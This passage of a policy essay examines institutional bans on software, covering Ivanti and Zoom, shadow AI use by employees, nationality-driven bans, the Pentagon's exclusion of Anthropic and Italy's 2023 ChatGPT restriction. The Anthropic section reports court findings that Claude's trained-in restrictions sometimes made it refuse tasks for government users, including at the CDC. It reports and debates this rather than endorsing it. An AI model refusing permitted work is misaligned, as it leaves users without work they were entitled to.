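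In January 2025 attackers were exploiting another flaw in Connect Secure. This time CISA's *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure, and ZTA Gateways* (2025) advised disconnecting devices only where a search had found a compromise, and advised a factory reset for "the highest level of confidence". CISA had moved back towards the approach it abandoned a year earlier, even though that approach depends on detecting break-ins.

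The attack of October 2026 does the most to weaken the case for reconnecting after a repair. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) describes a Connect Secure device that had every available patch. From 3 October an intruder used a chain of unknown flaws to run commands on it with full control, then extracted stored logins and searched the customer's directory for administrator passwords and disk recovery keys. The intruder also deleted log entries. Because the commands travelled inside ordinary web requests, the intruder left no web shell for a factory reset to remove, though new passwords would still have helped.

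By 2 November Ivanti had patched two more Connect Secure flaws that attackers had combined with the October one (Kovacs, 2026, *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*). Ivanti's software for managing employees' phones had similar trouble in the spring, when CISA gave agencies until 11 April to deal with a flaw that let attackers run code without logging in (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

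None of this makes the 2024 disconnection a mistake. Attackers were already inside these devices, and unplugging them ended the exposure through them faster than any patch could have. The weak point was the decision to let agencies reconnect them. The conditions for reconnecting covered the flaws and stolen passwords of January 2024, but an agency that met them all still had a product in which attackers would find new flaws in 2025 and 2026. In terms of the expected-cost comparison, the repair lowered the chance of an attack for a while, but probably by much less than the factor of ten in the invented example.

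### Zoom in 2020

The video-meeting company Zoom is a better example for supporters of temporary restrictions. When the pandemic closed offices and schools, Zoom grew by its own count from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, and the new users brought a lot of scrutiny.

Reporters and researchers found a string of faults in Zoom within about two weeks. On 26 March the news site Motherboard reported that Zoom's iPhone app sent data to Facebook, even about people with no Facebook account. On 31 March The Intercept reported that Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys, although Zoom's servers held them too. On 1 April the researcher Patrick Wardle published two flaws in the Mac version. Two days later the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that Zoom used weaker encryption than it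 claimed and sometimes sent meeting keys through servers in China, even when no participant was in China. Strangers were also breaking into lessons and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, a practice called "Zoom-bombing".

Institutions restricted Zoom quickly, but their rules differed. By 1 April SpaceX and NASA had barred their staff from using it. New York City's education department, which runs the largest school district in the US, told its schools around 3 April to move to other services as soon as possible. On 7 April Taiwan's government told its agencies not to use Zoom. News broke the next day that Google was blocking the desktop program on employees' computers, though they could still use Zoom in a browser or on a phone. Google sells a competing service, so its decision is weaker evidence of danger than the others. Singapore's education ministry suspended teachers' use of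 Zoom after strangers disrupted a geography lesson, then let them resume later in April with extra safeguards.

Zoom's founder, Eric Yuan, announced a 90-day security programme on 1 April, during which the company stopped developing other features and put its engineers to work on security and privacy. It turned on passwords and virtual waiting rooms by default for many users, let paying customers choose which countries' data centres handled their meetings, and moved all meetings to stronger encryption at the end of May. When the programme ended in July, Zoom had not published a promised report on government requests for data. It did not offer optional end-to-end encryption until October.

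New York lifted its ban on 6 May, after about a month, once Zoom had provided a version with stricter settings for the city's schools. The ban worked much as a temporary restriction should, since the city stopped schools from using Zoom, got changes that addressed the danger to pupils and then let teachers return.

### Whether the restrictions caused the repairs

Most of the bans on Zoom came too late to have prompted its security programme. Zoom removed the Facebook code on 27 March, one day after Motherboard's report and before any of the large restrictions. On 30 March, New York's attorney general wrote to the company and a user filed a class action over the Facebook data. Yuan then announced the 90-day programme before New York's schools, Taiwan or Google had restricted Zoom. Only the SpaceX and NASA bans came early enough to have influenced the announcement, and neither customer accounted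 for a large share of Zoom's business.

The threat of lost customers was also small compared with Zoom's growth. Daily participants reached about 300 million in April, when most of the bans were issued, though Zoom counts a person again for each meeting, so the number of people was lower. Revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 April was 169% higher than a year earlier. Zoom had also lifted its time limit on free meetings for many schools, so losing New York's classrooms can't have cost it much in direct sales. Supporters of restrictions could plausibly reply that a fast-growing company has more to lose from a bad reputation, and that bans by well-known institutions kept the story in the news, but this would make the bans one source of bad publicity among several.

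Restrictions probably had more influence on the details. New York's schools got settings designed for them, which press coverage alone probably would not have produced. But public criticism could also shape details. In early June Zoom planned to offer end-to-end encryption only to paying customers, and two weeks later, after privacy advocates objected, it included free users.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted later still. In November 2020 it announced a settlement over its allegation that Zoom had misled users about encryption since at least 2016. The settlement required Zoom to run a formal security programme and accept an independent assessment every two years. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement gave affected users no money. The FTC could not have caused the repairs of April and May unless Zoom already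 expected a case, but its order required Zoom to keep up the work after the public had lost interest, which no school or employer had the power to do.

Similarly, Ivanti released its first patches on 31 January 2024, the same day CISA ordered the disconnection, so the order cannot have produced them. The attacks had already given Ivanti reason to hurry. The order did change what customers did. Many organisations only install the patch, but CISA made agencies also rebuild their devices and replace passwords that intruders might already have.

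The two vendors also had very different amounts of money to spend on repairs. Zoom could put its engineers on security for three months while its revenue soared. After Ivanti took over the company that made Connect Secure, it went through large layoffs and budget cuts, which former employees told Bloomberg had weakened the product's security. Those employees may have grievances, and the product had serious flaws under its previous name too. But if they are right, customers who leave a vendor in that position give it a stronger motive to improve its product while leaving it less money to do so.

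## The case that bans drive use out of sight

Kaspersky's antivirus program and Ivanti's gateways ran on machines that IT staff controlled, and hardly any employee would have gone to much trouble to keep them. But someone who loses access to a chatbot at the office can open the same service on a phone a minute later. Many researchers and some government advisers think that banning chatbots mostly hides their use and can leave the institution knowing less about it than before.

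The argument is that people adopt unapproved tools because the tools help them finish their work. A ban ends approved access to a tool, but the work remains, so some people keep using the tool through personal accounts and devices. The institution then loses the logs, contracts and incident reports it would have had if the use had stayed in the open.

### Why staff use software nobody approved

Information-systems researchers have studied hidden use for more than a decade. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) say it happens because departments need tools faster than central IT staff can supply them, and because cloud services and consumer apps are easy to get. They also cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how common it is.

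The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view of motives. Its 2023 *Shadow IT* guidance describes hidden use as rarely malicious and lists common causes, such as too little storage, no way to share data with an outside partner, no approved messaging tool, or a slow process for requesting new software. It advises employers to avoid "unnecessary lockdowns" and to answer requests quickly. The guidance concerns restrictions that leave a real need unmet, so it does not claim that every ban backfires.

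Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders at 27 water, energy and communications organisations in Australia between December 2025 and April 2026 for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. Leaders at 26 of the 27 described unapproved AI use as common, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of people did it. Staff mostly used chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and help with code. Their employers often planned budgets four or five years ahead, so an approved tool could arrive long after staff had found their own.

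Staff have much less reason to hide their use of a banned tool if their employer offers a good substitute. Several of the Australian organisations blocked public chatbots only after they had given staff an approved one, usually Microsoft Copilot. Leaders thought this reduced hidden use but did not end it, partly because some staff found the approved tool less capable and habits had already formed. All 27 organisations also blocked DeepSeek on government advice. That ban probably gave staff little reason to use DeepSeek secretly, since other chatbots do much the same work.

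### What the institution loses

Leaders in the Australian study doubted that blocking could stop a determined employee, who can use a personal phone or photograph the screen. One said a ban may push use onto personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". Most of the organisations therefore preferred to monitor use and talk to the people involved. But these leaders were predicting the effects of a ban, and the study did not measure use before and after one.

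The visibility they feared losing was real. One organisation's data-loss software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the network, recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. It would have recorded none if employees had made the same uploads from their own phones. Infrastructure operators also have to show regulators how they handled data and made decisions, which is difficult if employees did part of the work through a chatbot and nobody kept a record.

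An employer that buys a chatbot can negotiate how long the vendor keeps its data and whether the vendor may train on it, while an employee with a personal account accepts the consumer terms. In September 2026 the NCSC warned that consumer services might store what staff enter or use it to improve the product, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* (2026).

A ban also means the institution hears less about mistakes. The NCSC asks employers not to blame or punish staff for hidden use, because colleagues who see someone punished will keep quiet about their own use. An employee who reports pasting a client's file into a banned chatbot must also admit to breaking the rule.

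In September 2026 the NCSC applied this advice to AI. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, 2026). The agency recommended open discussion and clear rules to reduce hidden use, but did not expect anyone to eliminate it.

A ban can drive some use out of sight and still reduce total risk. If a share n of users carry on and each becomes r times as risky, the ban raises total risk only if n × r is greater than 1, ignoring substitutes. If half the users carry on, for example, total risk rises only if each becomes more than twice as risky. Surveys can help estimate n, but there is very little evidence about r.

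The closest evidence for this is IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis cite. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of hidden AI use $670,000 more on average. IBM sells security products, and badly run organisations may have both more hidden use and costlier breaches, so the figure doesn't show how much of the extra cost came from hiding the use.

### What the surveys asked

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and its workplace findings come from the more than 32,000 who were workers. KPMG, a consulting firm, helped fund it, but a University of Melbourne team ran it independently. Respondents answered anonymously.

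The team asked employees how often they had behaved in particular ways at work. Of those who used AI, 44% had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies or guidelines (13% rarely, 31% at least sometimes), 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it in their work (19% rarely, 42% at least sometimes), and 48% had put company information into a public AI tool.

The 44% and 61% are shares of employees who use AI at work, though news stories often present them as shares of all employees. Because 27% of employees said they never used AI at work, the figures for the whole workforce are about 32% and 45%. The wording also covers some mild behaviour. The 44% includes people who broke a guideline once, and the 61% includes people who did not tell a colleague that a chatbot had drafted a paragraph, even if their employer had approved the chatbot.

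Other surveys give very different figures because they asked about different things:

- Microsoft found in late 2025 that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. The NCSC quoted this figure.
- Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, which an employer may or may not have minded.
- Thomson Reuters reported in 2026 that 34% of professionals admitted using AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned.

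Microsoft sells an approved alternative to consumer chatbots, and Thomson Reuters sells software to professionals, so both gain if employers worry about unapproved tools. Their headline figures may still be accurate, but none of them separates workplaces with a ban from those without one. The figures show that hidden use is common, which all sides accept, but not whether bans increase it.

### Workplaces with and without a ban

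Gillespie and colleagues grouped AI users by the kind of policy their organisation had, and compared how many in each group reported behaviour such as breaking AI policies or uploading sensitive company information.

| Organisation's policy on generative AI | Employees reporting that policy | AI users reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
| Policy that guides use | 41% | 56% |
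| No policy | 34% | 33% |
| Employee did not know | 19% | 38% |

The team concluded that outright bans may be ineffective, but the 67% figure is weak evidence for this. Where an employer has banned generative AI, almost any use of it breaks policy, so a high rate of violations among users is almost inevitable. An employer may also have imposed the ban because staff were already uploading sensitive files.

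The bigger problem is that only people who used AI could report misusing it, so anyone who stopped because of a ban dropped out of the count. Some people evidently did stop or never started, since 14% of the employees who never used AI at work said the tools were not approved or allowed. In an invented example, two firms have 100 employees each. A ban at the first firm leaves 20 people using AI, and 67% of them, or about 13, misuse it. The second firm has only guidelines, and 56% of its 70 users, or about 39, misuse AI. A survey of users would make the first firm look worse, although only a third as many of its employees misuse it.

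The table also shows that bans could explain little of the problem. If AI users are spread across the four groups in the same way as employees generally, about one in eleven of those who reported such behaviour worked under a ban. The rest had a guiding policy, no policy, or none that they knew of.

A Danish survey gives better evidence. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had still used one at work, and roughly 7% did so daily. So a good deal of unsupervised use starts without a ban.

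About 6% of the workers in the Danish survey said their employer prohibited chatbots. Use in those workplaces was roughly a third of the baseline rate among workers with similar characteristics in the same occupations. If the bans caused that difference, they stopped most people who would otherwise have used chatbots, and they would have raised total risk only if each remaining user became more than three times as risky. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, found that employers' restrictions often kept people from using ChatGPT.

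The bans may reduce chatbot use by less than the survey estimate. Employers did not impose bans at random, and those in sensitive fields may have had more cautious staff to begin with. Workers under a ban also had a reason to deny using a chatbot, particularly in a survey run with the national statistics office, which could link their answers to official records. Measuring how many people stop requires records of behaviour, such as those from Italy's 2023 restriction on ChatGPT.

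The Australian interviews include one apparent success for a ban. The only organisation that reported no hidden AI use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively, and its leader credited the blocking. The leader may be right, but the organisation would have reported the same thing if its staff had moved to their phones, and the interviews can't show which happened.

### The 2026 model of personal AI use

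In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) of Dakota State University used a quantitative model to study employees' use of personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT for work. They concluded that prohibition leaves risk close to the level with no controls.

The model has five levels of management, from a bare ban to continuous monitoring. The levels differ numerically in coverage, which is the share of seven kinds of technical control that an organisation runs. The controls include software that finds sensitive data, software that stops it leaving, and web filters that block particular sites.

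The model then calculates a gap, meaning the share of the protection in standard AI risk frameworks that an organisation cannot enforce. Those frameworks assume that the organisation owns the AI system. Bello and Hastings therefore assumed that only a quarter of the frameworks' protection could be enforced on an employee's own account. On paper the frameworks cover about 92% of the risks in the model, a figure implied by its results, so the starting gap is 1 − 0.25 × 0.92, or 0.77. Each added control closes part of it:

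gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage)

| Level | Active controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

The result about prohibition follows from the first row. Bello and Hastings defined level 1, prohibition, as a policy with no technical controls, so its coverage is zero and its gap is the baseline gap. The equations have no term for how many employees obey a rule, so even a ban that everyone followed would score 0.77.

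The definition also leaves out most real bans. Web filtering enters the model only at level 3, so an employer that forbids ChatGPT and blocks the site is no longer at level 1. To test its assumptions, the paper varied the enforceable share, originally set at a quarter, between 15% and 40%, which moved the level 1 gap between 0.63 and 0.86. But no value in that range could change the order of the levels, because each level has more controls than the one below it. The paper acknowledges that this direction is built in and describes the model as directional, not empirical. One person coded the 30 studies and framework documents on which the model is based.

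The model's conclusion depends on leaving out the share of employees who keep using personal accounts. If the gap at level 1 were multiplied by this share, and a ban cut the share to a third, as the Danish figures suggest, level 1 would score about 0.26. That is better than level 3 with everyone still using personal accounts. This version is no more realistic than the original, but it reverses the conclusion with one plausible assumption. The model does support a more modest point, that a written ban without any means of enforcement adds no technical protection. Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite its result to support the statement that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

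The incidents that Bello and Hastings collected don't show bans causing hidden use either. In 2023 three Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT confidential material, including source code, within about twenty days of the company allowing its use, and the ban came afterwards. In 2026 an employee of a US community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. This is the kind of use that worries the NCSC, but the bank blocked unapproved AI sites only after it had reported the leak to the US securities regulator.

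### Hidden agents

Almost all of this evidence concerns chatbots. Leaders in the Australian study said they had seen no hidden AI agents as of April 2026, though they might not notice an agent that nobody had approved. The NCSC warned in September that an attacker who takes over an agent could gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also make hidden use grow faster. An employee's agent can write scripts, schedule tasks and install other tools, some of which may run agents of their own. If hidden software spreads this way faster than IT staff find and remove it, the amount grows exponentially. Their argument rests on stated assumptions, and they have not measured either rate.

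Whether a ban on agents would backfire depends on how much more dangerous an agent becomes when it is hidden. IT staff can limit an approved agent's permissions, record its actions and cancel its passwords, but they can't do any of this for an agent they don't know about. If that made a hidden agent ten times as risky as an approved one, a ban would backfire if more than a tenth of users kept using agents. But an agent on a personal laptop with no login to the employer's systems can do less damage to those systems than an approved agent with access to them, so some employees would lower the employer's risk by switching to hidden agents.

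## The case that bans follow nationality and politics

Some critics, including several banned companies, think a lasting ban depends mostly on the vendor's home country and on how easily customers can switch, and much less on proven harm. A government may ban a foreign antivirus program without proof that it ever leaked a file, yet keep using a domestic product through which foreign spies have read its email.

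Kaspersky argued in court that Congress had singled it out and should instead have written a general law against any security vendor that does business in Russia, has servers there, uses Russian networks or gives information to Russian intelligence. That law would still have sorted vendors by country, but it would have applied the same criteria to Kaspersky's competitors. Tatel pointed out that the actual statute also ordered a wider review of how agencies remove suspect products.

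### Two breaches without a lasting ban

The critics' best evidence comes from two American vendors. The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network. Hackers broke into its systems in 2019 and added a back door to Orion updates that went out from about March 2020. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The White House later said the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and it blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

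CISA acted faster against SolarWinds than DHS had against Kaspersky. On the night of 13 December 2020, it told civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report by noon the next day. Over the following weeks, it set conditions for agencies that wanted to keep running Orion, including using a clean version and tightening security on the servers around it. Neither CISA nor Congress banned the product permanently. Instead, a May 2021 executive order led to secure development rules for all government software suppliers. SolarWinds stayed in business, and investors bought it for $4.4 billion in 2025.

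The 2023 breach at Microsoft led to even less restriction. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained a signing key, the secret Microsoft's servers use to certify logins, and used it to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. State Department staff noticed the intrusion that June, using logs that Microsoft charged extra for. In its 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still could not say how the hackers had got the key.

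CISA never told agencies to stop using Microsoft's email, and it wrote its two 2024 orders on the assumption that they would remain customers. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key and made more of its logs free. In April 2024, after Russian hackers had broken into Microsoft's own corporate email, CISA ordered affected agencies to replace exposed passwords. That December it issued a binding directive on safer settings for cloud services, starting with Microsoft's.

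### What the comparison supports

The table lists these cases alongside the others from the US government. The ratings for ease of replacement are rough judgements. Acronis is missing because the grounds for its exclusion are secret.

| Product | Vendor's home | Proven breach of US government systems | Ease of replacement | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | US | Yes | Moderate | Disconnected it, then allowed it on conditions |
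| Ivanti gateways | US | Yes | Moderate | Disconnected them until rebuilt |
| Microsoft cloud email | US | Yes | Very hard | Did not restrict its use |
| Kaspersky antivirus | Russia | None confirmed | Easy | Banned it with no end date |
| DeepSeek | China | None shown | Easy | Ordered its removal with no end date |
| Claude, at the Pentagon | US | None | Rivals available, but several systems relied on it | Excluded it with no end date |

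In this small set, only products with no proven breach were excluded indefinitely, so harm is a poor predictor of lasting bans. Of the critics' two factors, ease of replacement may decide whether agencies disconnect a breached product, since CISA temporarily cut off Orion and the Ivanti gateways but left Microsoft's email running. The vendor's home country seems to fit better with how long an exclusion lasts, with Claude as the exception.

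Other explanations fit some of the cases in the table. Agencies ran Orion on their own servers, so disconnecting it shut the intruders out. The 2023 hackers were exploiting a key held by Microsoft, which Microsoft could cancel to end the attack. CISA may have left the email service alone partly because agencies had little they could usefully disconnect.

Nationality also seems to matter more than ease of replacement when the two conflict. Small American phone companies had built their networks with equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE and had no cheap way to replace it. Congress wanted the equipment out anyway and set aside nearly $5 billion to pay for the work.

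### China's instruction on foreign security software

In January 2026 Chinese authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from roughly a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to two people cited by Reuters (*Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, The Times of Israel). The sources said officials feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the notice.

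The directive, which Bloomberg saw, told organisations to check whether they used the listed products and to replace them with domestic ones by the first half of 2026, Lee reported in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*. Bloomberg named 16 companies, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and CrowdStrike. The directive accused the vendors of ties to intelligence agencies without giving evidence or explaining the security problems. A separate notice from a securities regulator, dated 19 December 2025, mentioned "security issues" in Palo Alto's products.

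The reasoning closely resembles the American case against Kaspersky. Analysts told Reuters that security firms often employ intelligence veterans and work closely with their countries' defence establishments, and US law can compel American companies to hand over data. A Chinese official who accepted DHS's 2017 argument would have good reason to distrust Palo Alto.

Some details fit a political motive better than a security one. Four of the listed firms (Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty) told Bloomberg that they do not sell in China, so banning them removed little or no exposure. The order required Chinese replacements, which fits Beijing's long effort to reduce the country's reliance on Western technology. It also came while the US and China were in an uneasy trade truce and preparing for a visit by President Trump. Check Point and Palo Alto had recently published reports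 on hacking that they linked to China, although the sources did not connect those reports to the ban. Beijing could have listed the four firms as a precaution, since banning a vendor that nobody uses has no downside, but it published nothing that would let an outsider judge its motive.

China's government took the opposite position when a Chinese company was the target. In October it objected to the US order against DeepSeek, according to AP's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

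### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, an American company, does not fit a simple rule about nationality. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to firms suspected of ties to adversarial governments. But the case shows officials using a security power to settle a dispute over terms of use.

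The fullest account of the facts is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

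On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms, or he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, which would instead have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

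Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. The formal designation followed in early March. On the morning of 4 March a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Anthropic's chief executive about contract wording and thought the two sides were "very close".

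A ban that the vendor can avoid by signing a contract works somewhat like a conditional restriction, but here the condition was a change in what the customer could do with the product, not the repair of a flaw. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche defended the ban by saying that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk. In his view, command belongs to the president and the department, and no technology company should share it.

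### Two courts and two definitions

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August the California judge ruled on a 2010 law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. She found that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models through a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, leaving only its lack of trust in the company. The judge concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

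She also doubted that the officials believed their own assessment. While the designation was in effect, the government was discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with the company, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the 2018 supply-chain law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its use, and does not mention an adversary. According to the ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to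 block work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The judges also saw the same history differently. The California ruling describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve. It also accepts evidence that a deployed model is a fixed file, which Anthropic can't alter and which the Pentagon tests before use. That evidence makes sabotage during an operation implausible. It does less to address the worry about the next model, because Anthropic will have trained it too, and tests may miss a restriction that matters only in an unusual situation.

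By then the ban had taken effect at the Pentagon. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved Maven, its system for analysing intelligence data, to other models. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the department had aimed to stop by the end of August, but several systems relied on Claude, and it had meanwhile expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

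On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

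### The reply

Defenders of the American bans accept much of this pattern but deny that it shows bias. They argue that a product can harm its user in two ways. An attacker may exploit a flaw, with probability h, or the vendor's home government may force the vendor to cooperate, with probability k. The total chance of harm is roughly h + k, and fixing flaws lowers only h.

Suppose a domestic product has an h of 2% and a k of zero, while a foreign one has an h of 0.2% and a k of 1%. The domestic product is more dangerous today, at 2% against 1.2%. If repairs then cut h to a tenth for both products, the domestic product falls to 0.2% and the foreign one only to 1.02%, about five times as high. An agency that looks ahead could therefore keep the product with the worse record and remove the other without being prejudiced.

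Replacement costs support the same conclusion. A 2% risk of a $2 billion loss has an expected cost of $40 million. If moving the government's email to another supplier cost $5 billion, also an invented figure, the agency should stay with its vendor even if the repairs failed completely. When customers depend that heavily on a domestic vendor, repair is the only workable option, and the government has legal power over that vendor that it lacks over one in Moscow or Beijing.

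This answer works well for Kaspersky and also explains why China would distrust American security firms. But nobody can observe k, so officials can set it as high as their politics require. SolarWinds also showed that a rival state can get inside an American vendor without any legal power over it, so h is larger for domestic products than their buyers had assumed. And a vendor whose customers can't leave has less reason to fix problems. Public criticism can replace some of that pressure, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security in 2024, but that was after two serious breaches.

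The reply doesn't apply to Anthropic. No rival state controls the company, and the department could have bought from someone else without declaring a security risk. Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Supporters of the designation have to count a vendor's own refusals as a form of hostile control, which goes well beyond the argument DHS made in 2017.

### What each side expects for AI agents

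Both sides expect a government to ban an AI agent from a rival country quickly and permanently, perhaps before any incident. They also expect a widely used domestic agent to survive a serious breach, with a list of repairs to make and a disconnection of days or weeks at most. Seeing these outcomes would therefore do little to show which side is right.

Critics and defenders of the bans disagree about domestic agents whose makers fall out with the government. The critics predict more exclusions like Anthropic's, without a security incident, wherever a rival's model can do the job. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Defenders would expect such cases to stay rare,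 because an agency usually gains nothing by losing a domestic supplier it can regulate.

Ease of replacement may matter more for agents than it did for email. Many agent frameworks can run on several companies' models, so an institution can drop one model and keep the agent. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude the same day, and the Treasury had done so by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had Claude inside systems such as Maven, took about seven months. A domestic vendor's best protection against a political ban may therefore be to integrate its agent deeply into its customers' work, which would also make the agent harder to disconnect after a real breach.

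A banned foreign agent sold to an American owner would be a better test. If control is the real concern, the government should let the agent back in after the sale, much as OMB dropped the TikTok rules without citing any security repair. An agent from a friendly country would also test the theory, since defenders of the bans would expect officials to treat it like a domestic product and ask for repairs.

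## Whether people stop using banned software

Supporters of removing software assume that people will then stop using it, but critics of chatbot bans think many people keep using the chatbots secretly. Researchers can partly check these assumptions using records such as connections to a vendor's servers or the times at which programmers publish code, although few of these records count users directly.

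The results differ between devices that an institution manages, people's own devices and whole countries.

### Devices the institution manages

On managed devices, bans seem to end most use within months, and much of the remaining use comes from exemptions and from machines that nobody checked. The IRS blocked TikTok on 6,300 mobile devices, but TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023) counted more than 2,800 mobile devices in the criminal investigation division that could still reach the app. If the two counts don't overlap, the agency had blocked about seven in ten. About 900 of the division's employees could also open TikTok on their computers. According to Bloomberg Law, inspectors found nearly two dozen more devices with access in the communications division, which the agency fixed once it knew.

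The investigators kept their access openly. The agency rejected the recommendation to block the 2,800 devices and only later asked the Treasury for an exception, so one division had decided that the ban should not apply to it before anyone had agreed. TIGTA counted devices that could reach TikTok, and the number of people who opened it may have been much lower.

Kaspersky's software seems to have stayed in use in the US government for longer than the law allowed. The security ratings company Bitsight looked for signs of it in mid-2024, almost six years after the statutory ban took effect. Bitsight's *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban* reported that dozens of US government organisations, including several federal agencies, still appeared to be using it. This kind of measurement matches internet addresses to organisations, so a visitor's laptop on an agency's guest Wi-Fi could produce the same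 signal as an agency computer.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

After Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, its managers spoke to the authority's board by video two days later, and by 7 April the company had asked the authority to lift the order. The terms for a return came four days after that, in Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It ordered nine measures, but OpenAI needed to complete only seven of them by the 30 April deadline to get the restriction suspended. For those seven, it had to:

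- publish a notice explaining how it trained on personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users in Italy when they signed up or next logged in;
- give people tools to object to the use of their data, and to correct or erase false statements that ChatGPT made about them;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest";
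- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan by 31 May for proper age checks, which had to start by the end of September. None of the nine measures required a security fix, although the authority had cited the 20 March data breach when it announced the order.

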